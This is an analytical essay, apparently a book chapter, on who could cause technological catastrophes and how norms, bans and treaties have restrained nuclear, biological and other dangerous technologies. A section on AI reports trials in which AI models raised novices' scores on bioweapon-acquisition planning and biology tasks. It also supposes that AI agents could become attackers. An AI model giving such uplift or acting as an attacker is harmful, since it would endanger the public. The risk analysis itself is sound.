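Making something like a mirror bacterium involves steps that are too difficult for most people, and most people would not want to make one. A deliberate catastrophe requires a person or group with both the desire and the skill to cause it. How much protection this gives depends on how rare each is, whether they tend to occur together, and how quickly the skill is spreading.

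### Slivers of slivers

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2018), in *Enlightenment now*, made the best-known case for optimism. He starts with the proportion of people who want to commit mass murder, and argues that only some of them could devise an effective biological or cyber weapon. Only some of those would succeed, and only "the sliver of the sliver of the sliver" would end civilization rather than cause a disaster after which life goes on.

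Suppose one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, wants mass death. If one in a thousand of them is competent, one in ten of those succeeds, and one success in a hundred ends civilization, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.008. These numbers are invented to show how a few modest fractions can reduce a large risk.

The multiplication is correct, but the fractions can change. If a new technique made one in ten of the 8,000 competent, the expected number of catastrophes would rise to 0.8, even though nobody had become more malicious. It would also rise if people who wanted to cause a catastrophe were more likely than others to have the skill. Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found in *Engineers of Jihad* (2016) that engineers were heavily over-represented among violent Islamists, so technical training does not reliably keep people out of such groups.

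The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2017), in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?*, made a related objection to Pinker's earlier work on the decline of violence. Pinker's trends describe average behaviour, whereas Schneier worries about "the most extreme person with the most extreme technology". He thinks the power of such people may be growing exponentially, and that Pinker is betting that morality will improve faster. Schneier is right that averages are poor evidence about outliers. But Hanson knew of no data showing that small groups were doing increasing damage, and Sandberg found no strong trend either, so the exponential growth remains a conjecture.

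Pinker also argued that perfecting a germ for mass killing would take "Nazi-like experiments on living humans", which even terrorists would be unlikely to manage. *Enlightened concerns of tomorrow*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers that a Canadian team rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus for about $100,000. This is only a partial answer, because the team were professionals who copied a naturally evolved virus. The influenza experiments of 2011 are a better counterexample. Two laboratories made H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals by experimenting on ferrets, not people. But tests on ferrets don't show for certain how a virus will behave in people, which is the most important property of such a weapon, so a would-be mass murderer would still have to guess.

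### A bet on a million casualties

The astronomer Martin Rees made a much gloomier forecast in 2002. On Long Bets, a website for public wagers, he predicted that a single event of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Pinker bet against him in 2017, with $400 going to charity.

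Rees expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, Rees was thinking of both terrorist groups and "individual weirdos" with the mentality of people who write computer viruses, and he expected regulators to do no better than they do with drugs. Pinker replied that any extreme and specific event that has never happened is unlikely. He also suspected that pessimists get too much credit for being serious.

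Covid-19 then killed far more than a million people, but the bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from. In January 2021 the two men agreed to wait for better evidence, even though most experts then favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, according to their joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021). In 2022 they agreed to use an existing forecasting question, Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020). Rees would win if at least two of eleven listed agencies had said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Fewer than two had, so Pinker won on the agreed test.

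The result of the bet settles very little about the origin of the virus. Ridley, who has co-written a book on the possibility of a laboratory leak, thinks the wrong man won, because agencies of this kind were never likely to commit themselves. Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, agreed that winning did not resolve the scientific question, and had told Ridley he put the chance of a leak at 0.6. In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization judged that the available evidence favoured an animal origin but did not rule out a laboratory accident.

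If there was a leak, it could have happened without anyone involved wishing harm. Pinker's argument starts with people who want mass murder and narrows from there, so it leaves out accidents. The risk of accidents depends on how many people handle dangerous pathogens, and their good intentions reduce it only so far as they lead to care. The bet is also a poor guide to catastrophe in the sense used here, because a million casualties is less than a thousandth of the 1.2 billion deaths that would meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

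### Who has wanted everyone dead

Rees and Pinker agree that most people with the means to attack would hold back. Governments and terrorist groups with political aims have reason not to release a contagious disease, because they cannot predict where it will spread and it could kill their own people. Rees's nightmare is a deranged loner with biological training who thinks there are too many humans and doesn't care which of them die.

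A few people have wanted humanity to end, though they usually lacked the training to bring it about. In *Who Would Destroy the World?* (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres sorted them into apocalyptic believers, radical environmentalists, people who want to end suffering by ending life, and killers with a personal grudge against humanity. Eric Harris, one of the two shooters at Columbine High School in 1999, wrote in his journal that no one should survive. In May 2025, a man who thought it wrong to bring people into existence bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing only himself.

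In *Existential Terrorism* (2023), Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman found that several violent groups had shown an interest in destroying humanity, but that their ambition had vastly exceeded their ability. They judged the chance of terrorists causing an existential catastrophe to be extremely low in the near to medium term. They also described how terrorists with modest abilities could cause one by sabotaging a defence against some other danger.

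*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that bioterrorism has been rare and feeble mostly because the technology was out of reach, and that many people and groups would try to cause a catastrophe if it became widely available. The rarity of attacks fits this explanation as well as it fits Pinker's. Weapons that anyone can get provide better evidence. Almost any adult can drive a lorry into a crowd, as a man did in Nice in 2016, killing 86 people, but very few do. This suggests that the wish to kill strangers in large numbers is rare, although someone who wants to end humanity might have no interest in an attack on that scale.

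Taken at face value, surveys seem to show that many people want widespread destruction. Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux developed a "need for chaos" scale, and in one of their American samples 24 per cent agreed that society should be burned to the ground, which would be about 60 million adults nationwide. In 2021 they and three colleagues reported that, in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, some people with high scores wanted to rebuild society afterwards, while others seemed to enjoy destruction for its own sake.

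People who score highly say they are more willing to share hostile political rumours, so the answers do predict something. But sharing a rumour takes little effort, and agreeing with a violent metaphor is very different from doing years of secret and dangerous work. Some respondents also don't answer seriously. In an online opt-in survey by the Pew Research Center, 12 per cent of respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

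A survey of 5,000 people could not rule out that millions of people want to destroy humanity, even if everyone answered truthfully. If none of them said they wanted to, the true share could still be as high as about one in 1,700 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, or nearly five million people in a world of eight billion.

Airline pilots could each kill hundreds of people on any working day, so their record gives a rough idea of how often people with that power use it. Since 1990 investigators have blamed a handful of airliner crashes on a pilot's deliberate act. The clearest case is the Germanwings crash of 2015, in which the co-pilot killed himself and 149 others. Airlines employ a few hundred thousand pilots, so each year perhaps one pilot in every one or two million does this. That is close to the one in a million that Sotos assumed in his model of biotechnology. Pilots are screened,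 so the rate might be higher in the general population. But most of these pilots seem to have wanted to die themselves, and far fewer people would want to kill the whole species as well.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, came closest of any group to having both the desire and the skill to cause a catastrophe. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the world was about to end, and it had thousands of followers, a great deal of money, and members with scientific degrees. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members, some of them on death row, for their 2011 study of its weapons programmes, *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons*.

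The biological programme failed. In 1990 members sprayed what they hoped was botulinum toxin from vehicles, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. In 1993 they released anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but the bacteria belonged to a harmless strain used in vaccines. The cult's attacks with the nerve agent sarin were deadlier, killing eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and thirteen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Thousands more needed treatment. The death toll was still far lower than Asahara wanted, partly because members had made the sarin for the subway in a hurry and spread it crudely.

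Danzig and colleagues attribute much of the failure to how the cult worked. Asahara could order and fund a programme at once, but he gave important jobs to trusted followers rather than the best scientists, and nobody was well placed to tell him that the results were poor. This supports Pinker's claim that incompetence derails complicated plots.

The same study counts against his claim about defection. Once the leaders had turned to violence, they easily got others to join in, and they isolated or killed those who objected. Danzig and colleagues found no evident resistance to moving from single murders to mass murder. The police were also slow to act. They had plenty of grounds for suspicion before the subway attack, which the cult carried out partly to disrupt a raid it knew was coming.

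Aum failed because of its own mistakes, and outsiders did little to stop it. Danzig and colleagues compared the risk from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty. One cult's bad judgment is weak evidence about the next, especially if that group can learn from a detailed published account of what went wrong.

### Skill that is hard to write down

Aum had access to scientific papers, but its members lacked much of the practical skill that scientists learn at the bench. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the classic argument about such tacit knowledge in 1995, with nuclear weapons as their example. Most countries that built a bomb after 1945 took longer than the Manhattan Project, although they knew a bomb was possible and some had spies' reports or people who had worked at Los Alamos. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if everyone with experience of designing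 nuclear weapons retired without training successors, the world would partly "uninvent" the weapons. Because of tacit knowledge, Bostrom's claim that people can invent but cannot un-invent is not strictly true, although a later generation could relearn the skill.

An American experiment points the other way. Between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public information. They produced a design that experts judged workable. However, they did not have to make the plutonium or build the bomb, which are the stages where hands-on skill and materials matter most.

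Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applied the idea to biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which covers American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes as well as Aum. She found that knowledge stayed with particular people and teams, so it was easily lost when they left or when managers kept them apart. According to a summary of the book on Eukaryote Writes Blog, secrecy made this worse because managers who could not bring in outsiders to check the work had to trust reports from their subordinates, who could exaggerate. Secrecy also discouraged specialists from learning from one another, which they needed to do.

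This restraint works best against the people who most need to hide. A terrorist cell must be more secretive than a government, and it has fewer experts. But "failure" in these histories often means that a programme produced little of military use for its money. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and made large quantities of lethal agents. In 1979 anthrax escaped from one of its plants in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

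Biologists have also been turning tacit skill into kits, machines and services that customers can buy. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) nevertheless lists as a "myth" the idea that amateur biologists would supply bioterrorists with knowledge and tools. It quotes a writer who in 2008 imagined a world in which practically anybody of average intelligence could create new organisms in a garage. That world has been slow to arrive, as Brown and Duguid would have predicted. The household reactor never arrived, but biology has become cheaper. According to Rees and Pinker, the first draft of the human genome cost about $3 billion, and by 2021 reading a genome cost less than $1,000.

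The need for skill also does not protect against people who already have it. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an American army laboratory, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died before he could be tried, and a scientific panel later said that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, he had far more ability than Aum but apparently wanted to frighten people rather than kill as many as possible, since some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin.

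### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a model to compare the risk from hobbyists and disgruntled researchers with the risk from governments. In the model, an attacker must complete a series of independent steps to go from intending an attack to releasing a pathogen. The chance of completing each step rises with the attacker's resources from nearly zero to nearly one, most steeply somewhere in between. The model assumes that resources follow a power law, with very many weak actors and very few strong ones.

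If an actor has probability p of passing each step, its chance of passing all N steps is pᴺ. Weak actors are therefore very unlikely to complete a long chain. The table compares a million weak actors, with a 10% chance of passing each step, to ten strong actors, with a 90% chance. The numbers are invented, and each actor tries once.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes among a million weak actors | Expected successes among ten strong actors |
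|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 3.5 |

With ten steps, practically all the danger comes from strong actors, but with five, weak actors are the more likely culprits. Sandberg and Nelson also found that a powerful actor is the more likely perpetrator overall, but that weak actors can quickly overtake as the number of steps falls. Montague (2023) describes their paper as finding that weak actors make up most of the danger, which is true only when there are few steps.

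A service or machine that removes three steps can therefore matter much more than one that makes every step slightly easier. If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one lowers the chance of success most, so it is the most important to protect. The model's most doubtful assumption is that the steps are independent. A team that has managed four steps is probably skilled and has a better than average chance at the fifth, so long chains protect less than the table suggests.

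The table also leaves out motive. A state is much better able to make a pathogen than a hobbyist is, but as Rees and Pinker point out, it has strong reasons not to release one that could spread to its own people. Releases by the most capable actors might therefore be mainly accidental, as with the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

### What AI adds to a novice

AI could weaken this restraint by giving untrained people some of the help an experienced colleague would give. Researchers have tested this with written tasks and, more recently, in a laboratory.

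Access to AI models greatly improves people's performance on written tasks. In a small trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had the model Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on several sets of computer-based biology problems. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with the internet alone. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison.

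In the laboratory, by contrast, AI models gave novices no clear advantage. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial that the research organisation Active Site ran between June and August 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Some could use AI models and the others relied on the internet. Over about eight weeks they attempted five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The biggest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, but even this could plausibly have been due to chance.

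We would expect this contrast if tacit knowledge matters. Someone following a model's instructions still needs steady hands, and has to notice a contaminated dish before they can ask the model about it. But the main result rests on about four people in one group and five in the other, far too few to rule out a sizeable benefit from AI. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

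Small gains at each step can compound over a long chain. If AI raised a novice's chances 1.4-fold at each of five independent steps, it would raise the chance of finishing more than fivefold. At the ends of the plausible range for the gain per step, the chance of finishing would fall to about a fifth of what it was or rise more than a hundredfold. In the table above, a 1.4-fold gain at each of five steps would raise the weak actors' expected successes from 10 to 54. The strong actors have little room to improve because they already pass each step nine times in ten. The trial is therefore good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but poor evidence that it made no difference to the risk. The models have improved a great deal since then.

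AI may also extend what experts can do. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) cites recent work in which scientists used AI to produce novel viruses, and argues for building several layers of defence before anyone demonstrates an AI-enabled weapon. Such help matters most for people like Ivins, who already have the laboratory skill. AI agents may even become attackers themselves, and the threats of prison and death that deter most people would not apply to them.

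### Shrinking the residual

If skill spreads, the remaining way to limit the number of potential attackers is to reduce the number of people who would misuse it, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual". He thinks this would achieve little, because estimates of how many attackers it would take to cause devastation are uncertain by several powers of ten. If the number is equally likely to fall in any of k powers of ten, halving the apocalyptic residual lowers the probability of devastation by only about 0.3/k, where 0.3 is the base-10 logarithm of 2.

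His example is a technology that lets an ordinary person kill at least a million people. He considers the true figure roughly equally likely to be a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everybody alive. That range spans about four powers of ten, so halving the residual would cut the risk by 7.5 per cent, a tenfold reduction would cut it by a quarter, and a hundredfold reduction would cut it by half.

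The formula assumes that the technology is already easy to use, so that many people are both willing and able to cause a catastrophe. While only a few thousand specialists can use it, it may well be that none of them wants to, and halving the share of willing people would then nearly halve the risk. Bostrom accepts this and suggests that laboratories could screen applicants more closely in the first years after a dangerous discovery, and that the delay would give others time to prepare. Such screening would have to catch people like Ivins, whom the army had trusted for decades.

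Ćirković thinks Bostrom says too little about where the apocalyptic residual comes from. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of these people, and calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye is an astrophysicist in Mao's China who sees Red Guards beat her father to death. She comes to despise humanity, and later contacts aliens and invites them to invade. Ćirković thinks totalitarian movements produce such people both among followers, who learn to glorify death, and among victims, who lose all sympathy for the world. He would therefore oppose totalitarian regimes and ideologies and try to deradicalize people they have already radicalized. He is hopeful about the victims, because somebody who hated tyranny probably had decent moral instincts to begin with.

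Ćirković also warns that governments may expand surveillance to catch the apocalyptic residual, become more totalitarian, and so drive more people into it. By Bostrom's arithmetic, though, this backlash would matter little, because doubling or halving the residual changes the risk by only a few per cent if the number of attackers needed really is so uncertain. Ćirković would reply that many attacks probably need a minimum number of people working together, so a smaller residual might never produce a large enough team.

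Ćirković's main evidence is a novel, and the real cases fit his argument unevenly. Harris and Kaczynski grew up in the United States, and Aum recruited its scientists in democratic Japan. Aum was a small tyranny whose leader nobody could contradict, and Ćirković defines totalitarianism broadly enough to include ideologies as well as states. But that definition covers almost any apocalyptic cult, and opposing dictatorships abroad would have done nothing to stop Aum, which formed in Tokyo.

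## Norms, bans and treaties

Very few people want to destroy civilization. Most of those who could create a very dangerous technology are scientists, managers and officials who mean no harm but want to publish, make money or protect their country. They may hold back if they expect others to do the same and if they would not lose too much by doing so.

### Keeping the chain reaction secret

Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reports that leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, disliked secrecy and suspected him of wanting to profit from the patent.

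The discovery of fission made the matter urgent. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work. In a memoir in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission released neutrons, the particles that could carry on a chain reaction. The letter was more tentative. Szilard wrote that physicists should perhaps prevent publication, and that he would send a cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot about fission without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

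Fermi had at first answered Szilard's request for secrecy with "Nuts!", but by then he had agreed to withhold Columbia's results. On 31 March Szilard's group cabled a fuller plan to Paris. Physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay publication. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr and a rival group in Washington agreed to cooperate. Joliot refused, and the effort largely collapsed, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history.

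The official wartime history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), attributes Joliot's refusal to one letter already printed in an American journal. Weart found several reasons. A news agency had wrongly reported that Americans had already found the crucial neutrons, so the secret seemed to be out. Joliot believed in open science, and he needed the credit to raise money for nuclear power. He thought a bomb was many years away, because it seemed to need tons of natural uranium. He also doubted that everyone would obey a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. Only Paris and Columbia were doing this kind of experiment, but Joliot and Fermi both assumed that laboratories everywhere were racing to do the same work. If they had known, the two teams could have kept the secret for a while.

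In April, French physicists published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about it.

A second attempt succeeded a year later, as German troops overran France. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used to build a reactor, and this time Columbia persuaded him not to publish. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper that pointed the way to plutonium. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit arranged for American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them, and within weeks his committee had stopped all sensitive publication. The scheme was voluntary. German scientists later measured carbon, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Publishing Fermi's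 result could have corrected their mistake, although Germany also gave its bomb project far less money and labour than the United States did.

The physicists had agreed to keep a secret from an enemy, which was easier than agreeing not to build a weapon, and many of them then helped to build it. Their silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Bostrom calls censorship at best a stopgap, because other people can make the same discovery. The carbon result suggests that a stopgap can still be valuable when the other side is in a hurry.

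### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some feared that a harmless laboratory bacterium might acquire a gene that made it poisonous, resistant to antibiotics or able to cause cancer. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other American scientists asked colleagues worldwide to suspend certain experiments. Many protested, but everybody complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

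About 150 scientists met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, together with lawyers and 16 journalists. They decided to resume most of the work, with containment matched to the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) describes four levels of containment. The lowest required laboratory coats and banned eating at the bench, while the highest required airlocks, showers and filtered air. For riskier work, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that could barely multiply outside a laboratory. The participants put off a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs. They expected to relax or tighten the rules as they learned more.

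The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American biology, turned these principles into guidelines. Every institution that takes NIH money must follow them, and companies that take none have done so voluntarily, according to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025). Control of funding therefore provided much of the enforcement that Szilard had lacked.

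Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, reports that scientists went on to do hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments with no documented hazard to public health. Asilomar therefore probably did not prevent a disaster, though it is good evidence that scientists will stop when colleagues ask them to. They also gave up fairly little, since the moratorium lasted about seven months. They wanted to get back to work under their own rules before somebody else imposed stricter ones. Capron, a participant, recalls in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that people there "were mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work". The scientists who want a halt on mirror life are asking for a longer sacrifice, since their proposed halt has no end date.

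Berg doubts that the same method would work where economic self-interest is strong or people disagree deeply about ethics. An essay that the Center for Genetics and Society republished in 2025 objects to treating Asilomar as a model, because the conference made scientists the judges of their own work. The conference also left out biological warfare, which Berg says still seemed far in the future. By 1975 the Soviet Union had set up a secret organization to apply the new genetics to weapons.

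### When cheating pays

States face a harder version of Joliot's choice, because a state that keeps a promise while its rival cheats may lose a war. Suppose a state gains g by cheating, others detect it with probability p, and detection costs the cheat L. Cheating then pays, in this simple model, when

g > pL.

Good verification raises the chance of detecting a violation (p). Cheap substitutes for the banned technology lower the gain from violating (g), because a state gives up less by complying. The number of actors matters most where one violation is enough to cause a catastrophe. If each member independently has a 95 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all comply is 77 per cent with five members and about one in 17,000 with 190.

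### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today only nine do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, almost every other country has promised not to acquire them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects these countries' nuclear material. Plants that make bomb fuel are usually large and expensive, so inspectors and spies have a reasonable chance of finding them. Even so, Iraq hid much of its programme until it lost the Gulf War in 1991.

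Sandberg argues in *Differential Technology Development* that political pressure has held back nuclear proliferation more than law has. Many countries that could build nuclear weapons have a substitute for them. Germany, Japan and South Korea rely on American promises to defend them, which cost much less than arsenals of their own. North Korea had no ally it trusted to protect it from the United States, and it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for security assurances. Russia later broke those assurances, which may make other countries less willing to follow Ukraine's example.

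Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Deterrence cannot explain all of this, because the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, nor the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, though neither enemy had them. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of this restraint to a "nuclear taboo". Public support for the taboo may be weak. In a survey Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, about 60 per cent of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers.

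Historians have found many moments when restraint nearly failed. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small warning charges around a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain thought war had begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning.

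Nielsen probably overstates when he writes that in each case one man chose to stop a full-scale nuclear exchange. Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors could have waited for ground radar to confirm the attack. A nuclear torpedo would not necessarily have led to a wider war. Some people take such incidents as evidence that the safeguards worked, and others as evidence that the world was lucky. Both can be right, since a safeguard that depends on which officer is on duty works only some of the time.

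The long peace is only limited evidence that the risk of nuclear war is low. If the risk were the same every year, a yearly risk of 4 per cent would give less than a 4 per cent chance of getting through the 81 years since Nagasaki without a nuclear war, so the average risk was probably lower than that. But a yearly risk of 1 per cent, which is still considerable, would give a 44 per cent chance. Nielsen asks whether people can go another thousand years without using the weapons. At 1 per cent a year, the chance is about one in 23,000.

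Some attempts to make deterrence safer created new dangers. For a time the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Bostrom notes that this raised the risk of accidents, and several of the bombers crashed. Missiles in hardened silos could survive an attack, but a large number of them also threatened the other side's missiles. Submarines were better because they reduced what either side could gain by striking first. Bostrom also thinks a change of attitude in just a few powerful states would help a great deal, since Finland and Sweden would not fear each other even if both could strike first.

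Restraint on the number of nuclear weapons has weakened. Glaser (2025) said in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies* that the number was rising for the first time since the Cold War. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall count 188 parties to the treaty and credit it with keeping people safe from biological warfare. They note that no state has been documented attacking another with a biological agent since the treaty took effect. Such attacks were also very rare in the three decades before it, so it is hard to say how much credit the treaty deserves.

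The treaty has no means of verification, and the Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept its official documents, broke it from the start. Around the time it ratified the treaty, the Soviet government was setting up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug industry while developing weapons from plague, smallpox and other diseases. When anthrax escaped at Sverdlovsk in 1979, officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

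A contagious weapon would have been of little use to the Soviet Union, which already had thousands of nuclear warheads. But p and L were so low that even a small gain could make cheating worthwhile. The same tanks can grow bacteria for vaccines and for weapons, so a satellite photograph of a factory is weak evidence of what it makes. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later emigrated, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The Americans had in fact ended their programme, but without inspections neither side could show that it was complying.

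Governments spent years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks failed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspectors would miss real weapons programmes but might expose drug companies' trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have an inspectorate. Syria joined that treaty in 2013 and still used chemical weapons afterwards, but inspectors established that it had. Sandberg thinks the taboo against biological weapons is slowing their spread for now. The taboo has most effect on governments that did not much want the weapons anyway, and it would be weaker against one that found a way to protect its own people.

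### Ozone and carbon

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, every country has agreed to stop making CFCs, and countries have eliminated about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying chemicals the treaty covers. Scientists expect most of the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

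A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits once it expected to be able to sell substitutes. Under the Montreal Protocol, richer countries paid poorer ones to switch, and members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. According to figures the economist Scott Barrett cites in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the American government expected the protocol to cost the country $21 billion. It expected more than a trillion dollars in benefits even if no other country acted, largely because fewer people would die of skin cancer, so the United States had little reason to cheat.

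Scientists can detect banned emissions by sampling the atmosphere, without relying on countries' own reports. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and emissions soon fell again.

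Governments agreed in 1992 to limit greenhouse gases, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2025. Cuts have been difficult because almost everyone uses fossil fuels, substitutes were expensive for a long time, and each country is tempted to leave the cuts to others, as in Bostrom's Type-2b. Verification is a smaller obstacle, since fuel statistics give a fair idea of what each country burns. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target and has no penalties, and the United States left it for a second time in January 2026. The most encouraging change has been the fall in the cost of solar power, by nearly 90 per cent during the 2010s, and many countries now build solar plants because they are cheap.

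| | Actors who matter | Verification | Gain from cheating | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Nine armed states, and dozens that could try | Fairly good, because fuel plants are large | High for a state that fears attack | Protection by an ally, if the ally is reliable |
| Biological weapons | Every state, and many laboratories | Poor | Low for most states, but so is the risk of punishment | Other weapons |
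| CFCs | A few large producers | Good | Low | Available within a few years |
| Carbon dioxide | Nearly everyone | Fairly good | High | Expensive at first, now much cheaper |

Biological weapons are the worrying case. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have mostly complied, but mainly because they had little to gain from violating it. Better biotechnology could increase that gain without anyone noticing.

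### Will whatever can be invented be invented?

People who doubt that bans can work often say that any possible technology will arrive sooner or later. Sandberg discusses Bostrom's more careful version, the "technology completion conjecture", which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that technology could provide. For example, in 1991 engineers built a calculating engine that Charles Babbage had designed in the nineteenth century. Nielsen objects that there are too many possible technologies to make them all. That is true of particular devices, but Sandberg points out that the conjecture concerns capabilities, and many different devices can provide the same one, just as different kinds of bomb can destroy a city.

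The conjecture has no deadline, so delaying a technology cannot refute it, but past bans show how long delays can last and under what conditions. Sandberg's list of failures includes margarine, which Canada prohibited from 1886 to 1949 under pressure from dairy farmers, and strong encryption, which the American government tried to keep from spreading in the 1990s. Drug laws have also failed to stop the drug trade. In each case many people wanted the thing and could make or copy it on a small scale. Sandberg's successes include blinding laser weapons, which states banned in 1995 before anyone had used them in battle, and human cloning, which most countries forbid and hardly anyone wants. Another possible example is the cobalt bomb, a design for spreading extreme radioactivity that Szilard described in 1950. Several states could presumably build one, but as far as Nielsen knows none has.

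Sandberg concludes that bans can work when the technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority makes and enforces the decision. None of the bans he studied was completely effective. He expects that someone will eventually develop deadly technologies that are cheap and easy to hide, even if the law forbids it.

He may be right, but his own evidence suggests a way to delay it. He finds that bans affect research more than they affect the use of existing technology, because most researchers work openly and depend on employers and grants. Criminals in the drug trade have been inventive, but a huge market funds their efforts. A lone attacker who wants to release a pathogen has no such market, and would probably rely on methods that law-abiding scientists had already discovered and simplified. If a ban kept those scientists from doing that work, the attacker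 would have to do it alone.

### Narrow limits and a map

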